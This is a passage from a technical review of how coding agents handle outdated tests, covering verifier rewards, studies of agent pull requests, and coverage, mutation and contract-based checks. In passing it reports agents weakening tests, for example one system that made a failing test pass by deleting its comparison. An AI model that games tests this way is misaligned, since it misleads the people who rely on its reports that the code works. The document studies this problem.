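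They then used the verifier as a training reward. The table shows the percentage of issues the trained models resolved on three benchmarks. The DeepSWE Verifier also works without running code, but it doesn't search the repository.

| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
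| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Running the tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Dockerless did nearly as well as the tests, but the tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points. Dockerless also needs a reference patch, which exists for old issues but not for new work.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches. Its verifier reads the full record of an agent's work and gives a score s between 0 and 1. In training, a patch that passes the tests receives a reward of 1 + s, and a finished patch that fails receives s. The model trained this way resolved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one rewarded on test results alone.

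Under this formula, a failing patch can never get a higher reward than a passing one, so the verifier can't compensate when an unfair test fails a correct patch. It can help when a wrong patch passes. If all eight attempts at a task pass, the model can't learn anything from the tests alone. But if the verifier scores seven of them at 0.9 and a wrong one at 0.2, the wrong one gets a below-average reward and training discourages it.

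A verifier that is good at picking the best patch can still be unsafe to use as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking patches, and training with one collapsed. That verifier's scores were poorly calibrated (they didn't match the actual chance that a patch was correct), and it often gave high scores to failed attempts.

Some of these verifiers also depend indirectly on execution. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that choosing among 26 attempts with such a verifier resolved 42.8% of issues, but only 37.6% when the verifier saw the final patch without the record of the agent's work. The paper treats this drop as a sign that verifiers rely on superficial cues, which may be partly right. But the full record can also include the output of tests the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence. Running model-written tests can also mislead, because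 for a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with tests. Ugare and Chandra treated the test results as the truth, and Zeng and colleagues trained Dockerless only on examples in which the verdict matched the test results. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) says its verifier can't replace high-quality tests, because its training relies on patches that such tests have checked.

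The 200 patches behind the 93% result came from live-SWE-agent, using Gemini 3 Pro. When Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests, the score of an agent with the same name and model fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, which means that about 15.5% of its passing patches were wrong. If that rate applied to the 100 passing patches here, a perfect judge of correctness would reject 15 or 16 of them. It would then agree with the tests on only about 92% of the 200 patches, and so score slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5 despite judging every patch correctly.

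This also limits how much such a verifier could help find stale tests. An agent that correctly traced the old `unwrap()` test in jsoup would predict a pass and have no reason to look further. The trace could be more useful than the prediction, because it would show the step where the test discards the effect of the change.

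## What agents do with tests in real pull requests

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, October 2026) covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. It classifies 18,375 of them as agent-supported because an agent left a trace, such as its name on a commit or a branch. The other 95,759 had no such trace, so it counts them as human-authored.

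Milanese and colleagues used a statistical model to compare pull requests of equal size within the same project. They estimate that, in a typical project, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests change test code, compared with 45.8% of human-authored ones. The raw shares are nearly equal, at 60.1% and 59.4%, but they don't account for the agents doing more of their work in projects that test less.

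### New tests and edits to old ones

Milanese and colleagues also compared each test method before and after the pull request. They call a test linked if it calls a production method that the pull request added, changed or deleted, either directly or through a helper. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, 57.5% of the agent-supported ones and 55.1% of the human-authored ones changed at least one linked test. The larger differences were in the kind of change:

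| Pull requests that changed code and tests | Agent-supported | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Added a linked test | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| Modified a linked test | 21.7% | 26.4% |
| Deleted a linked test | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Added a test with no detected link | 57.7% | 47.3% |
| Modified a test with no detected link | 44.9% | 52.8% |
| Deleted a test with no detected link | 4.6% | 7.2% |

Milanese and colleagues suggest that an agent can write a new test from the current change, but has to work out what an old test is for before editing it. Developers may also give agents tasks that call for new tests. If agents take on more of the work, outdated tests may accumulate, though the researchers say that only studying each project over time could show this.

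The table leaves out pull requests that changed no tests, and this matters because agents change tests in more of their pull requests. Suppose that agents add a new test to many small changes that people would have submitted without one. The share of agents' test changes that involve old tests would then fall, even if agents updated old tests just as often as people do. Multiplying the share of pull requests that change tests by the share of those that modify a linked test gives

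- agent-supported: 0.550 × 0.217 ≈ 12%
- human-authored: 0.458 × 0.264 ≈ 12%

This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate models and some pull requests change only tests. But it suggests that agents may edit existing tests of the changed code about as often per pull request as people do.

The model's control for size may also exaggerate the gap, because size includes test code. In pull requests that change both test and production code, tests make up about 50% of the changed lines in agent-supported ones and about 44% in human-authored ones. At equal total size, the agents have therefore changed less production code, so they have fewer chances to make an old test outdated.

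An earlier study by the same group, *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), found a much wider gap. The researchers read 339 agent-supported and 294 human-authored pull requests that touched tests, in four programming languages. Of the agent-supported pull requests, 20.6% both changed production code and modified existing tests, compared with 43.5% of the human-authored ones. The study didn't compare pull requests within the same project, so part of the gap may come from which projects used agents.

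### The quality of agents' tests

In the October study, tests that agents added looked much like other tests in the same project. Tests with assertions averaged about 2.4 in both groups. Agents' tests were less likely to have no assertions (6.4%, compared with 10.6%). Part of that difference may come from helper methods, because the study didn't count assertions inside them and people's tests called them somewhat more often (24.8%, compared with 20.6%). The evidence on test smells, patterns that make tests hard to read or maintain, was inconclusive.

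When agents modified an old test, they added or rewrote an assertion somewhat more often than people did (23.5% vs. 19.6%), and removed or rewrote one equally often (about 14%). Edits left no explicit check in 458 of the 57,858 tests that agent-supported pull requests modified (0.8%), compared with 1,658 of 336,752 in people's pull requests (0.5%). Most of these cases came from a handful of projects, and some may be harmless because the check moved into a helper.

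In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) searched the lines that agents added to test files for assertions. They found weak checks or none in 80.2% of 86,156 sets of edits. This is much worse than the October figures, though different agents, languages and definitions probably explain much of the difference. "Weak" includes checking only that a value exists or that a condition is true. Because the search covered only added lines, an edit to the setup of a well-written test counts as having no assertion. Newly created files avoid this problem, and among them the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Weak checks matter for staleness because a test that only checks whether a value exists will keep passing when the correct value changes.

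Milanese and colleagues could build and run the tests for 3,619 pull requests from 95 projects. They found no clear difference in coverage of the changed production code between agent-supported pull requests and the others. After the pull request, tests ran 51.3% of new production lines in the agent-supported group and 48.1% in the other group, a gap that chance could explain. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 44.5% of the classes they ran, compared with 55.6% for people's tests, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

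### Changed lines that no existing test runs

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, July 2026) studies 4,882 pull requests by agents, 4,350 in Python and 532 in Java. The pull requests come from AIDev (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code across 116,211 repositories. The dataset stops at August 1, 2025.

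Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed production code, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed tests. Including those that changed only tests, 2,671 pull requests changed tests. Of these, 1,983 added tests and 1,500 modified existing ones, with 812 doing both.

To see how well the existing tests covered the agents' code, the researchers undid the agents' test changes, ran the existing tests on the new code, and checked which of the new or edited lines ran. They could do this for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones. The existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 1,079 of the Python pull requests (64.8%), the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

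Much of the shortfall in Python seems to come from files that the tests never loaded. Python normally runs the import lines at the top of a file when a test loads it, yet the tests missed 58.4% of the import lines that agents added. Some of these files may be scripts or examples that nobody tests. Missing software or an unavailable online service could also have kept some tests from running on the researchers' machines, which would make the projects look less well tested than they are.

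On average, the agents' own tests raised coverage of the changed lines from 70.5% to 86.1% across the 64 Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and from 24.8% to 34.5% across the 605 Python ones. But coverage rose in only 23 of the Java pull requests and 136 of the Python ones. In Java, existing tests often covered every changed line already. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests with no gain added new tests, which suggests that the tests exercised other code or didn't run properly.

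A test can be valuable without raising coverage, like the online shop's test with an order of exactly 50. Dipongkor and colleagues' figures therefore show how much code the agents' tests reached, but are weak evidence of how well the tests checked that code.

### Trends and merge rates

In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (January 2026), Haque, Ingale and Csallner examined a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. The share of pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July 2025.

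Most of that rise came from Codex, which first appears in the data in May. By July it accounted for about 70% of the pull requests, and the share of its pull requests with tests had risen from 31% to 58%. Excluding Codex, the share rose only from about 33% in May to 38% in July. The figures don't show whether the agents had improved or people had started asking for tests more often.

| Agent | Pull requests with tests, July 2025 | Merge rate with tests | Merge rate without tests |
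|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 58% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Claude Code | 55% | 72.1% | 70.6% |
| Copilot | 44% | 56.8% | 53.8% |
| Devin | 34% | 44.1% | 60.6% |
| Cursor | 23% | 71.6% | 75.6% |

Across all closed pull requests in the subset, most agents' merge rates were about the same with or without tests. Devin's pull requests were merged much less often when they included tests, but pull requests with tests were also larger, and larger changes give reviewers more to object to.

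A merge is weak evidence that anyone examined the tests. Half of Codex's pull requests with tests closed within 0.01 hours (about 36 seconds) of opening. Developers may have reviewed the code before opening the pull request, but the public record doesn't include any such review.

The tests often changed again before the pull request closed. Later commits revised a test file from the initial submission in 59% of Devin's pull requests with tests and 4% of Codex's. Haque and colleagues couldn't reliably tell whether an agent or a person had made those later edits.

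### What these figures can show about stale tests

None of these studies counts stale tests. Milanese and colleagues ran the old tests on the old code and the new tests on the new code, so their results don't show whether an edited test had broken or still passed.

Dipongkor and colleagues ran old tests on new code to measure coverage. The same runs could show which of the tests that agents modified would have passed without the edit. Counting these tests would be useful because most of the evidence so far on agents updating passing tests comes from benchmarks, not real projects, though the count would still miss stale tests that nobody edited.

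If no existing test runs the changed lines, that is good evidence of missing checks, because a passing result then gives no information about how those lines behave. But it doesn't show whether any old test is outdated. The shop's test of the FREEPOST code could be outdated without running any changed line, and the test with orders of 80 and 20 can be outdated even though it runs the changed line. The 27.0% figure for Python is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how common outdated tests are.

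A low rate of edits to old tests could mean that agents neglect them, or that few of them needed an edit. A developer who adds a feature in a new file, or tidies a function without changing its behavior, may have no old test to update. People often leave tests alone too. Milanese and colleagues cite research from before coding agents on 61 open-source Java projects, half of which touched tests in fewer than a quarter of their bug-fixing commits. To measure neglect, researchers would need to know how many tests each change made outdated and how many of those the agent updated.

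Rules for linking tests to code can also mislead. jsoup's `unwrap()` test called the corrected `isInlineable()` only through other methods, so the October study's rule would probably have counted the developer's edit to the test as unrelated to the fix. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a looser rule that accepted an existing test if its file name resembled that of the changed code. An outdated test with a similar file name would satisfy this rule even if the pull request did not change it.

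### Which work the studies observe, and whose it is

All of these studies use public repositories, but their samples differ greatly. The AIDev subset contains fairly popular projects, while the median project in the October study had three stars. Milanese and colleagues also required at least ten pull requests of each kind, which left 391 of the 22,932 repositories where they had found signs of agents.

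The data also include only merged pull requests. If an agent updated an old test before the merge because a reviewer told it to, the edit still counts in the agent's favour. Pull requests that reviewers rejected for leaving old tests outdated don't appear at all.

Dautovi and Wu's work shows how much selection can matter. They paired agents' pull requests with human ones from the same repository, opened within 90 days of each other. In the resulting 1,454 pairs, 32.5% of the agents' pull requests included tests, compared with 23.7% of the human ones. But among the agents' pull requests that they couldn't include in a pair, 45.8% had tests. Both groups together come to about 40.5%, so simply requiring a human counterpart lowered the agents' rate by about 8 points. (They also had a language model judge whether each change came with suitable checks, but it agreed poorly with human raters, who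 agreed poorly with each other.)

Researchers also can't easily separate agents' work from people's. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that agents leave, including configuration files, branch names and co-author lines in commits. Some agents have settings that control whether commits mention them, so an agent's work can be counted as a person's. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits, but the 13% may include some unmarked work by agents. Milanese and colleagues point out that such mistakes could either exaggerate or hide a difference. A trace also doesn't show how much of the pull request the agent wrote.

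Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, traced authorship line by line in ten TypeScript projects. They attributed a test to an agent only if the agent had written every line, so a single human edit made it count as a human's test. By this rule, agents wrote the tests in 16.4% of the 2,232 commits that added any. In one project, agents had written all the tests in the 26 commits that added any, but by the latest release people had removed or modified every one of those tests, so the project dropped out of the comparison of test quality. That comparison covers only the agent tests that survived unchanged and leaves out the ones that people had to maintain.

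## Trials of coverage and mutation testing as substitute signals

A stale test produces no failure message, but an agent can still measure how thoroughly a passing suite checks a change. Coverage and mutation tools report specific places where tests may be weak, and an agent could investigate those places as it now investigates failures.

### Leads from a suite that passes

The simplest signal is changed code that no test runs. The agent lists the lines that the commit added or edited, runs the suite with a coverage tool, and picks out any of those lines or branches that didn't run. This finds untested production code but doesn't identify a particular test, so the agent still has to decide whether to extend an old test or write a new one.

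An agent can also look for coverage lost between versions. It runs each old test on both the old and the new code and records how much of the targeted method the test covers each time. If a test used to cover the whole method and now covers only part of it, the change may have stopped the test from exercising some behaviour.

In mutation testing, the agent uses a tool to make mutants of the changed lines in the new code, then runs the tests that reach those lines. If a mutant survives, no test depends on the detail it altered, and the tests that ran it are candidates for an update.

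An alternative that takes less compute is to run the existing tests on both versions of the code and select those that run changed lines but pass both times. This amounts to mutation testing with the old code as the only mutant.

After the online shop changes `total > 50` to `total >= 50`, the existing test, with orders of 80 and 20, still reaches 100% line and branch coverage. Mutants that turn `>=` back into `>` or change the threshold to 49 or 51 survive, while one that replaces `>=` with `<` makes the test fail. The three survivors show that the test needs another order with a total around 50.

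Coverage would have revealed the gap if the developer had left `total > 50` alone and added a separate `if total == 50` with its own `return 0`. Every order would cost the same as with `>=`, but the old test would never reach the new `return`. It would run five of the function's six lines and three of its four branches, so line coverage would fall to 83% and branch coverage to 75%.

None of this helps when only the requirement has changed, such as when the shop raises its threshold to 60 and nobody edits the code. The table compares the two situations.

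| Lead | Code changes to "at least 50"; test uses 80 and 20 | Requirement moves to 60; code stays at 50, tests use 49 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code that no test runs | No gap | No changed code |
| Coverage lost between versions | Stays at 100% | No second version to compare |
| Surviving mutants | "Above 50" survives | The tests kill the mutants around 50 |
| Passing on both versions | Flags the test | No second version to run |

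Mutation testing can make the second situation worse. If the shop wanted free shipping to start at 60 but its test still used only orders of 80 and 20, the tool would report surviving mutants around 50. An agent told to kill them would probably add a test in which an order of 50 ships free, which would raise the mutation score but give the suite one more wrong test.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* examines a related problem, LLM-written tests that enforce faults in the code. The researchers put faults into 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make each test pass and cover those lines. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would flag a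 later fix as an error. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. After several more commits, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so.

### Why coverage missed `unwrap()`

jsoup's old `unwrap()` test ran the corrected code but removed the new line breaks before its comparison. A coverage tool records each line as it runs, whatever the test later does with the result, so a coverage report looks much the same for the stale test and the developer's repaired one.

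Shang and colleagues had suggested that TEBench's agents check coverage, but on the jsoup commit Codex CLI took adequate coverage as a reason to stop. The agents' average F1 was only 33.1% on the 33 commits with only stale tests, although coverage reports should have been more useful there because the developers' edits had changed coverage. Nobody has repeated the trial without the reports, so how much they contributed to that score is unknown.

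Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) ran a more direct trial in *Covered Is Not Checked*. They randomly disabled assertions in the test suites of 11 Java projects. A disabled assertion still ran with the same arguments, but the test ignored its result, so coverage stayed the same. They measured how many artificial faults each suite detected. On commons-cli, the full suite detected 90.6% of the faults, and the suite with every assertion disabled detected 48.6%. The latter could still detect faults that made the program crash. Detection fell on all 11 projects as the researchers disabled more assertions, which a coverage report would not have shown.

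### Counting only the code that tests check

Checked coverage, which David Schuler and Andreas Zeller proposed in 2011, tries to fix this weakness by counting only code that affects an assertion. As *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) explains, a tool starts from the values in a test's assertions and uses dynamic slicing to trace back through the run and find every statement that helped to compute them. Checked coverage is the number of statements found this way, divided by the number that ran. In Schuler and Zeller's experiments, an average of 24% of the statements that ran did not affect any assertion. Their opening example, which *Silent Success* (2026) cites, has 83% ordinary coverage and 0% checked coverage, because no computed result reaches an assertion.

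But a value can influence an assertion without being able to make it fail. In the shop, the charge depends on the comparison with 50, so the changed line counts as checked even though no test places an order of 50. In jsoup, the stripped text comes from the full HTML, so slicing would probably count `isInlineable()` as checked by the old `unwrap()` test.

 

Instead of slicing, Rahman and colleagues' tool, Veritas, takes each branch outcome that the tests run, forces the decision to go the other way, and reruns the tests that reached it. The outcome counts as checked only if a test that used to pass now fails because of the change. Across the 11 projects, the tests ran 32,944 branch outcomes, of which 79.8% were checked. For another 18.2%, the program took a different path but every test still passed. The rest were unclear, mostly because the altered program never finished.

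Full branch coverage didn't guarantee that tests checked every outcome. Of 2,609 methods in which the tests ran every branch outcome, 867 (33.2%) had at least one that the tests didn't check. One of these methods was the `toString()` method of a class in commons-cli. Tests ran all eight of its branch outcomes but checked only that the returned text existed and began with a certain prefix, so seven of the eight could change unnoticed.

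Test suites seem to miss more faults in code controlled by outcomes they don't check. In jsoup, 15.4% of covered outcomes could change without causing a test to fail. Where one of these outcomes controlled a piece of code, the suite missed an artificial fault at 79.2% of the places tested, compared with 32.3% where the tests checked the outcome.

Rahman and colleagues also compared their results with slicing on six projects. Of the outcomes that slicing counted as checked, 19% could change without any test failing. Slicing also identifies which test checks an outcome, and in 36.6% of those cases the identified test still passed when the outcome changed. The old `unwrap()` test would probably be such a case. Slicing is also hard to use in practice, since the tool produced no result for three of the 11 projects.

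Forcing branches still wouldn't flag either of this report's main examples, because one failing test is enough for an outcome to count as checked. In the shop, forcing the comparison to be true gives the order of 20 free delivery, and forcing it to be false charges the order of 80 for delivery. The test fails both times. In jsoup, the old `unwrap()` test would keep passing if the indentation rule were reversed, but the layout tests that the developer corrected would fail.

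A coarser measure is whether a method is pseudo-tested, meaning that tests run it but none of them fails when a tool removes all its code. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) examined more than 28,000 methods and found pseudo-tested ones in every project. They concluded that developers wouldn't think most of these were worth the effort of better tests. The shop's `delivery_charge()` isn't pseudo-tested, because an empty version returns nothing and the test fails. This measure can find code that tests barely check, but most stale tests are weak in a much narrower way.

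### Surviving mutants as a detector

Mutants can expose narrower gaps, such as the missing order of 50, but many also survive up-to-date tests. In TESTEVO-BENCH, Wang and colleagues mutated only lines that the commit had added or changed, with at most ten mutants per file. The developers' updated tests, each run on its own, covered about 80% of the lines in the relevant methods but killed only 46% to 48% of these mutants on average. About half of the updated tests had no usable mutants. Among the rest, an agent that flagged every test with a surviving mutant would probably flag at least half, even though developers had just updated them.

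Scoring the whole suite together gives far fewer survivors, because a mutant survives only if every test misses it. But one good test hides the weakness of the others. After the jsoup commit, the corrected layout tests would kill a mutant that put line breaks in the wrong places, and nothing would point to the stale test, `unwrap()`. Whole-suite scoring may still satisfy a team that cares only whether the suite would catch the bug.

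An agent could instead flag a test only if its mutation score falls after a change. This rule flags too few tests rather than too many. Only 6 of the 571 outdated tests in Tian and colleagues' PRBench met it. A fall can also be misleading, because the two versions of the code don't have the same mutants. *Latent Mutants* (2025) gives the example of a developer who deletes a statement, perhaps only to tidy the code, and so removes the mutants made from it.

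Some survivors don't reveal a weakness at all. An equivalent mutant differs from the original program in its text but behaves the same on every input, so no test can kill it, and no tool can identify every such mutant. Rahman and colleagues' sample of 22 undetected branch changes gives an idea of how varied the causes are:

- In 11 cases, the tests needed a different input, like the shop's order of 50.
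- In 8, the change didn't affect the result that mattered, for example because it only skipped a shortcut or a check before writing to a log.
- In 2, the result changed visibly but no test checked it, as with `unwrap()`.
- The last was an error in the measurement.

The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but it suggests that an agent that strengthens an assertion for every surviving mutant will often be wrong. Rahman and colleagues' larger analysis supports this. Of the 12,822 surviving mutants they analyzed, 53.2% never changed the path that any test took. Unless the code makes a different path impossible, catching these mutants requires a new input, because no assertion on the existing runs could detect the change.

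Running time is the other obstacle. If a suite takes five minutes to run and a tool makes 2,000 mutants of the whole program, running the full suite on each mutant would take almost seven days. If the tool instead makes ten mutants of the changed lines and runs only the tests that reach them, which take 15 seconds per mutant, the job takes two and a half minutes.

Restricting mutants to changed lines can miss effects elsewhere in the program. *Specification Inference for Evolving Systems* (2023) describes a broader category, commit-relevant mutants, whose behaviour the code change affects. The corresponding score is the share of these mutants that the tests kill. According to the paper, mutating a whole code base is usually infeasible in continuous integration, where a project builds and tests every change automatically.

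*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that the effort of reviewing mutants from a rule-based tool often outweighs the computation the tool saves. In the paper, a language model produced subtler faults when it was shown the existing tests and asked for mutants they would miss than when it was asked without the tests.

### MuMuTestUp and the repair of known outdated tests

MuMuTestUp, the system for which Tian and colleagues built PRBench, uses coverage and mutation results to improve a test already identified as outdated. It receives the test, the production method the test targets, and the code changes from the pull request. A language model removes irrelevant context and writes a first update, which the system then compiles and runs.

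What happens next depends on the result:

- If the test fails or doesn't compile, the system finds the line responsible and writes instructions for a repair. It can search the project for the correct name when the model has invented one.
- If the test passes but misses some lines or branches of the target method, the system marks them in the code and asks the model to reach them.
- If mutants survive, the system marks each one in the same way and asks for assertions that would kill it.

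The model receives all the instructions together and tries again, for up to four rounds. The system stops early only if line coverage, branch coverage and the mutation score all reach 100%. It keeps the best version from any round, since a later attempt can be worse.

In one case, a test compared a property's type with an identifier that the pull request had replaced. ReAccept made the test pass by removing the comparison, whereas MuMuTestUp kept the comparison and updated the identifier.

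The table shows results with GPT-4.1 on PRBench. TestUpdater is an earlier system that also gives the model feedback from test runs. All figures are percentages.

| System | Tests that pass | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuMuTestUp | 78.28 | 88.94 | 63.36 | 72.39 |
| MuMuTestUp without mutation feedback | 76.71 | 89.54 | 66.87 | 65.88 |
| MuMuTestUp without branch feedback | 78.46 | 89.60 | 61.11 | 72.31 |
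| TestUpdater | 56.22 | 84.44 | 52.83 | 62.05 |
| ReAccept | 62.17 | 82.81 | 48.28 | 56.71 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 48.86 | 86.94 | 51.40 | 61.20 |

Mutation feedback raised the mutation score by 6.5 points but lowered branch coverage by 3.5. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model divides its attention when given both kinds of instruction. Coverage and mutation scores count only tests that ran successfully, so each row covers a somewhat different set of tests. When they compared systems only on tests that both had repaired, MuMuTestUp was still ahead.

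These results are good evidence that mutation feedback leads to better repairs, but they provide little evidence about detection. Tian and colleagues gave MuMuTestUp the outdated test every time, and 556 of the 571 tests had already failed or not compiled, so an agent could have found those with an ordinary run.

The same loop would make a poor detector without major changes. The average mutation score was 72% even after its repairs, so a rule that flagged any test below 100% would still flag many tests the system had just updated. It would probably also miss the old `unwrap()` test, which targets a method the jsoup commit didn't change.

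Each update took about 42 seconds and cost 6 cents with GPT-4.1, roughly three times as much as the earlier systems. Mutation testing accounted for only 14% of the time. Running the system on all 2,000 tests in a project would cost about $119 and take 23 hours if it handled them one at a time.

### Mutation testing at Meta

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta used to protect apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram against privacy bugs. A language model reads about a past bug and writes a similar fault, called a mutant, into the current code. If the existing tests miss the mutant, the model writes a test to catch it. ACH produced 571 new tests from 10,795 classes. In review sessions, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they saw, although they judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy.

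Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage. A system that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded them, even though each one caught a fault that every existing test had missed.

Foster and colleagues checked a sample of 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent to the original code. A language model asked to spot the equivalent mutants had a precision of 79% and a recall of 47%. Precision rose to 95% and recall to 96% after a simple program stripped out added comments and discarded mutants identical to the original. Many of the mutants had been easy cases because their only change was a comment claiming to introduce a bug.

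Foster and colleagues say that equivalent mutants have no direct effect on their engineers, who review only finished tests. Each of those tests has killed its mutant, which proves that the mutant wasn't equivalent. An agent looking for stale tests starts instead from mutants that no test has killed, so some of them may be equivalent. It could rule this out by writing a test that kills a surviving mutant before treating it as a gap. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* used this check to choose its faults.

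A later Meta system tries to generate a failing test when the existing suite passes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a proposed code change as a mutant of the code before it. A model tries to write a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. Only 2.5% of the tests did so, covering 4.0% of the changes examined. A second version of the system infers the purpose of the change and the mistakes a programmer might make in carrying it out, then targets those mistakes. With this version, the figures were 6.4% of tests and 7.9% of changes.

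Most such failures are false alarms, because developers usually intend the changes in behaviour. Automated filters and language-model judges cut the number that people had to review by about 70%. The researchers then asked 41 engineers whether a particular change in behaviour was intended. Eight (19.5%) confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Engineers could dismiss an intended change within a few minutes, partly because the question described the behaviour, so they didn't have to read a test.

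An intended change is useful information for test maintenance. In the shop, the system might write a test that expects a shipping charge of 5 on an order of 50, which passes on the old code and fails on the new. The developer would then get a question such as "Shipping on an order of 50 used to be 5 and is now free. Is that expected?" A yes would confirm the new rule, and an agent could then change the expected charge to 0 and add the test to the suite. The agent would still have to work out whether any old test needed changing.

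## Trials of behavioural contracts and written intent as substitute signals

Once a developer confirms that an order of exactly 50 should ship free, an agent can turn the answer into a behavioural contract, a statement of what code must do that a program can check. A contract usually has a precondition, which states what inputs a function accepts, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it finishes. The online shop's postcondition could be a short function that compares the charge with the rule:

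```python
def contract_holds(total, member, charge):
    if total >= 50 or member:
        return charge == 0
    return charge == 5
```

To find out whether a test checks this rule, the agent needs code that breaks the rule. The old version of `delivery_charge()` breaks it by charging a non-member 5 for an order of 50. The existing test, with orders of 80 and 20, passes on that version, so it doesn't check the new rule. But the test of printed addresses also passes, and that test needs no change.

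A more selective check runs the tests on the old code, calls `contract_holds()` after every delivery calculation, and lists the tests that pass even though the code broke the contract. These tests exercise the new rule but don't verify the result. The check should find jsoup's old `unwrap()` test, which passes even though the old code breaks the indentation rule during the test.

It would also list any other test that prints a wrongly placed link, even if layout is irrelevant to what that test checks. It would miss the shop's test with orders of 80 and 20, because neither order breaks the contract. No one seems to have tried this check on stale tests.

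The check also works when the shop raises its threshold to 60 and nobody edits the code, as long as the contract comes from the shop's decision. With `total >= 60` in the contract, the current code violates it in any test with an order of 50, because the charge is 0 and should be 5. The agent lists such a test because it passes despite the violation. If the agent had taken the rule from the code, the contract would still have `total >= 50`, every order would satisfy it, and the agent would miss the outdated test.

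### Sources of contracts

The table shows what threshold an agent could learn from each source in the shop's two situations.

| Source | Code changes to "from 50"; test uses 80 and 20 | Shop decides on 60; code stays at 50, tests use 49 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed runs | Above 20, and at most 80 | 50 |
| Code | 50 | 50 |
| Documentation | 50, if somebody updated it | 60, if somebody updated it |
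| Commit message or pull request | 50, if the author mentioned it | Nothing, because there is no commit |

Daikon, a long-established tool, infers contracts by recording the values of variables while a program runs and reporting the conditions that held every time. Zhang and Zhai (2026) note in *POSTCONDBENCH* that such methods depend heavily on test coverage. A contract inferred from a test suite therefore misses behaviour that the suite's inputs don't exercise. For example, Daikon could infer from orders of 80 and 20 that the charge is always 0 or 5, which is true under any threshold.

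Code gives the most precise answer, but documentation is the only source in the table that could give the right answer in both situations. Neither is enough alone, so an agent could derive a contract from each and look for inputs on which the two disagree. A disagreement at 50 would show that either the code or the documentation is out of date, but not which one.

### Contracts written by language models

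Language models can write contracts from any of the written sources. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions that models wrote from natural-language descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, including some that Daikon missed.

Zhang and Zhai tested five models on 420 methods from 121 Python and Java projects, giving the models the code, the comments or both. A set of postconditions counted as correct if it held throughout the project's tests, and as complete if all of the method's roughly 24 faulty versions also violated it. The table gives percentages averaged over all three kinds of input.

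| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 25.5 | 80.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 20.7 | 82.2 | 29.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4 | 9.4 | 39.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 22.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 6.4 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Some errors were also easy to prevent. Of 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude, 54% misused the contract language. A short guide to the language raised Claude's share of correct sets from 62.9% to 81.4%, though its share of complete sets rose only to 28.3%.

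Another 34% of the incorrect sets required behaviour that neither the code nor the comments supported. These mistakes are more dangerous for test maintenance, because an agent might rewrite a good test to match an invented rule. In 78% of the incomplete sets that Zhang and Zhai inspected, the postconditions did not constrain the method's return value enough. A typical example would be "The charge is 0 or 5".

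An incomplete contract can be useful for finding stale tests, because it only has to describe what changed. If the change affects an order of 50, a contract that covers that order correctly would be enough, even if it left out members.

The definition of "correct" is a bigger problem. Zhang and Zhai treat the current code as right, which is reasonable for their purpose. But if the shop had decided on 60 and left the code at 50, they would count a contract copied from the code as correct and the right one as incorrect. The gap between correctness and completeness was widest when models saw only the comments, and Zhang and Zhai conclude that code supplies most of the detail needed for completeness. However, code that hasn't been updated can't reveal that a requirement has changed.

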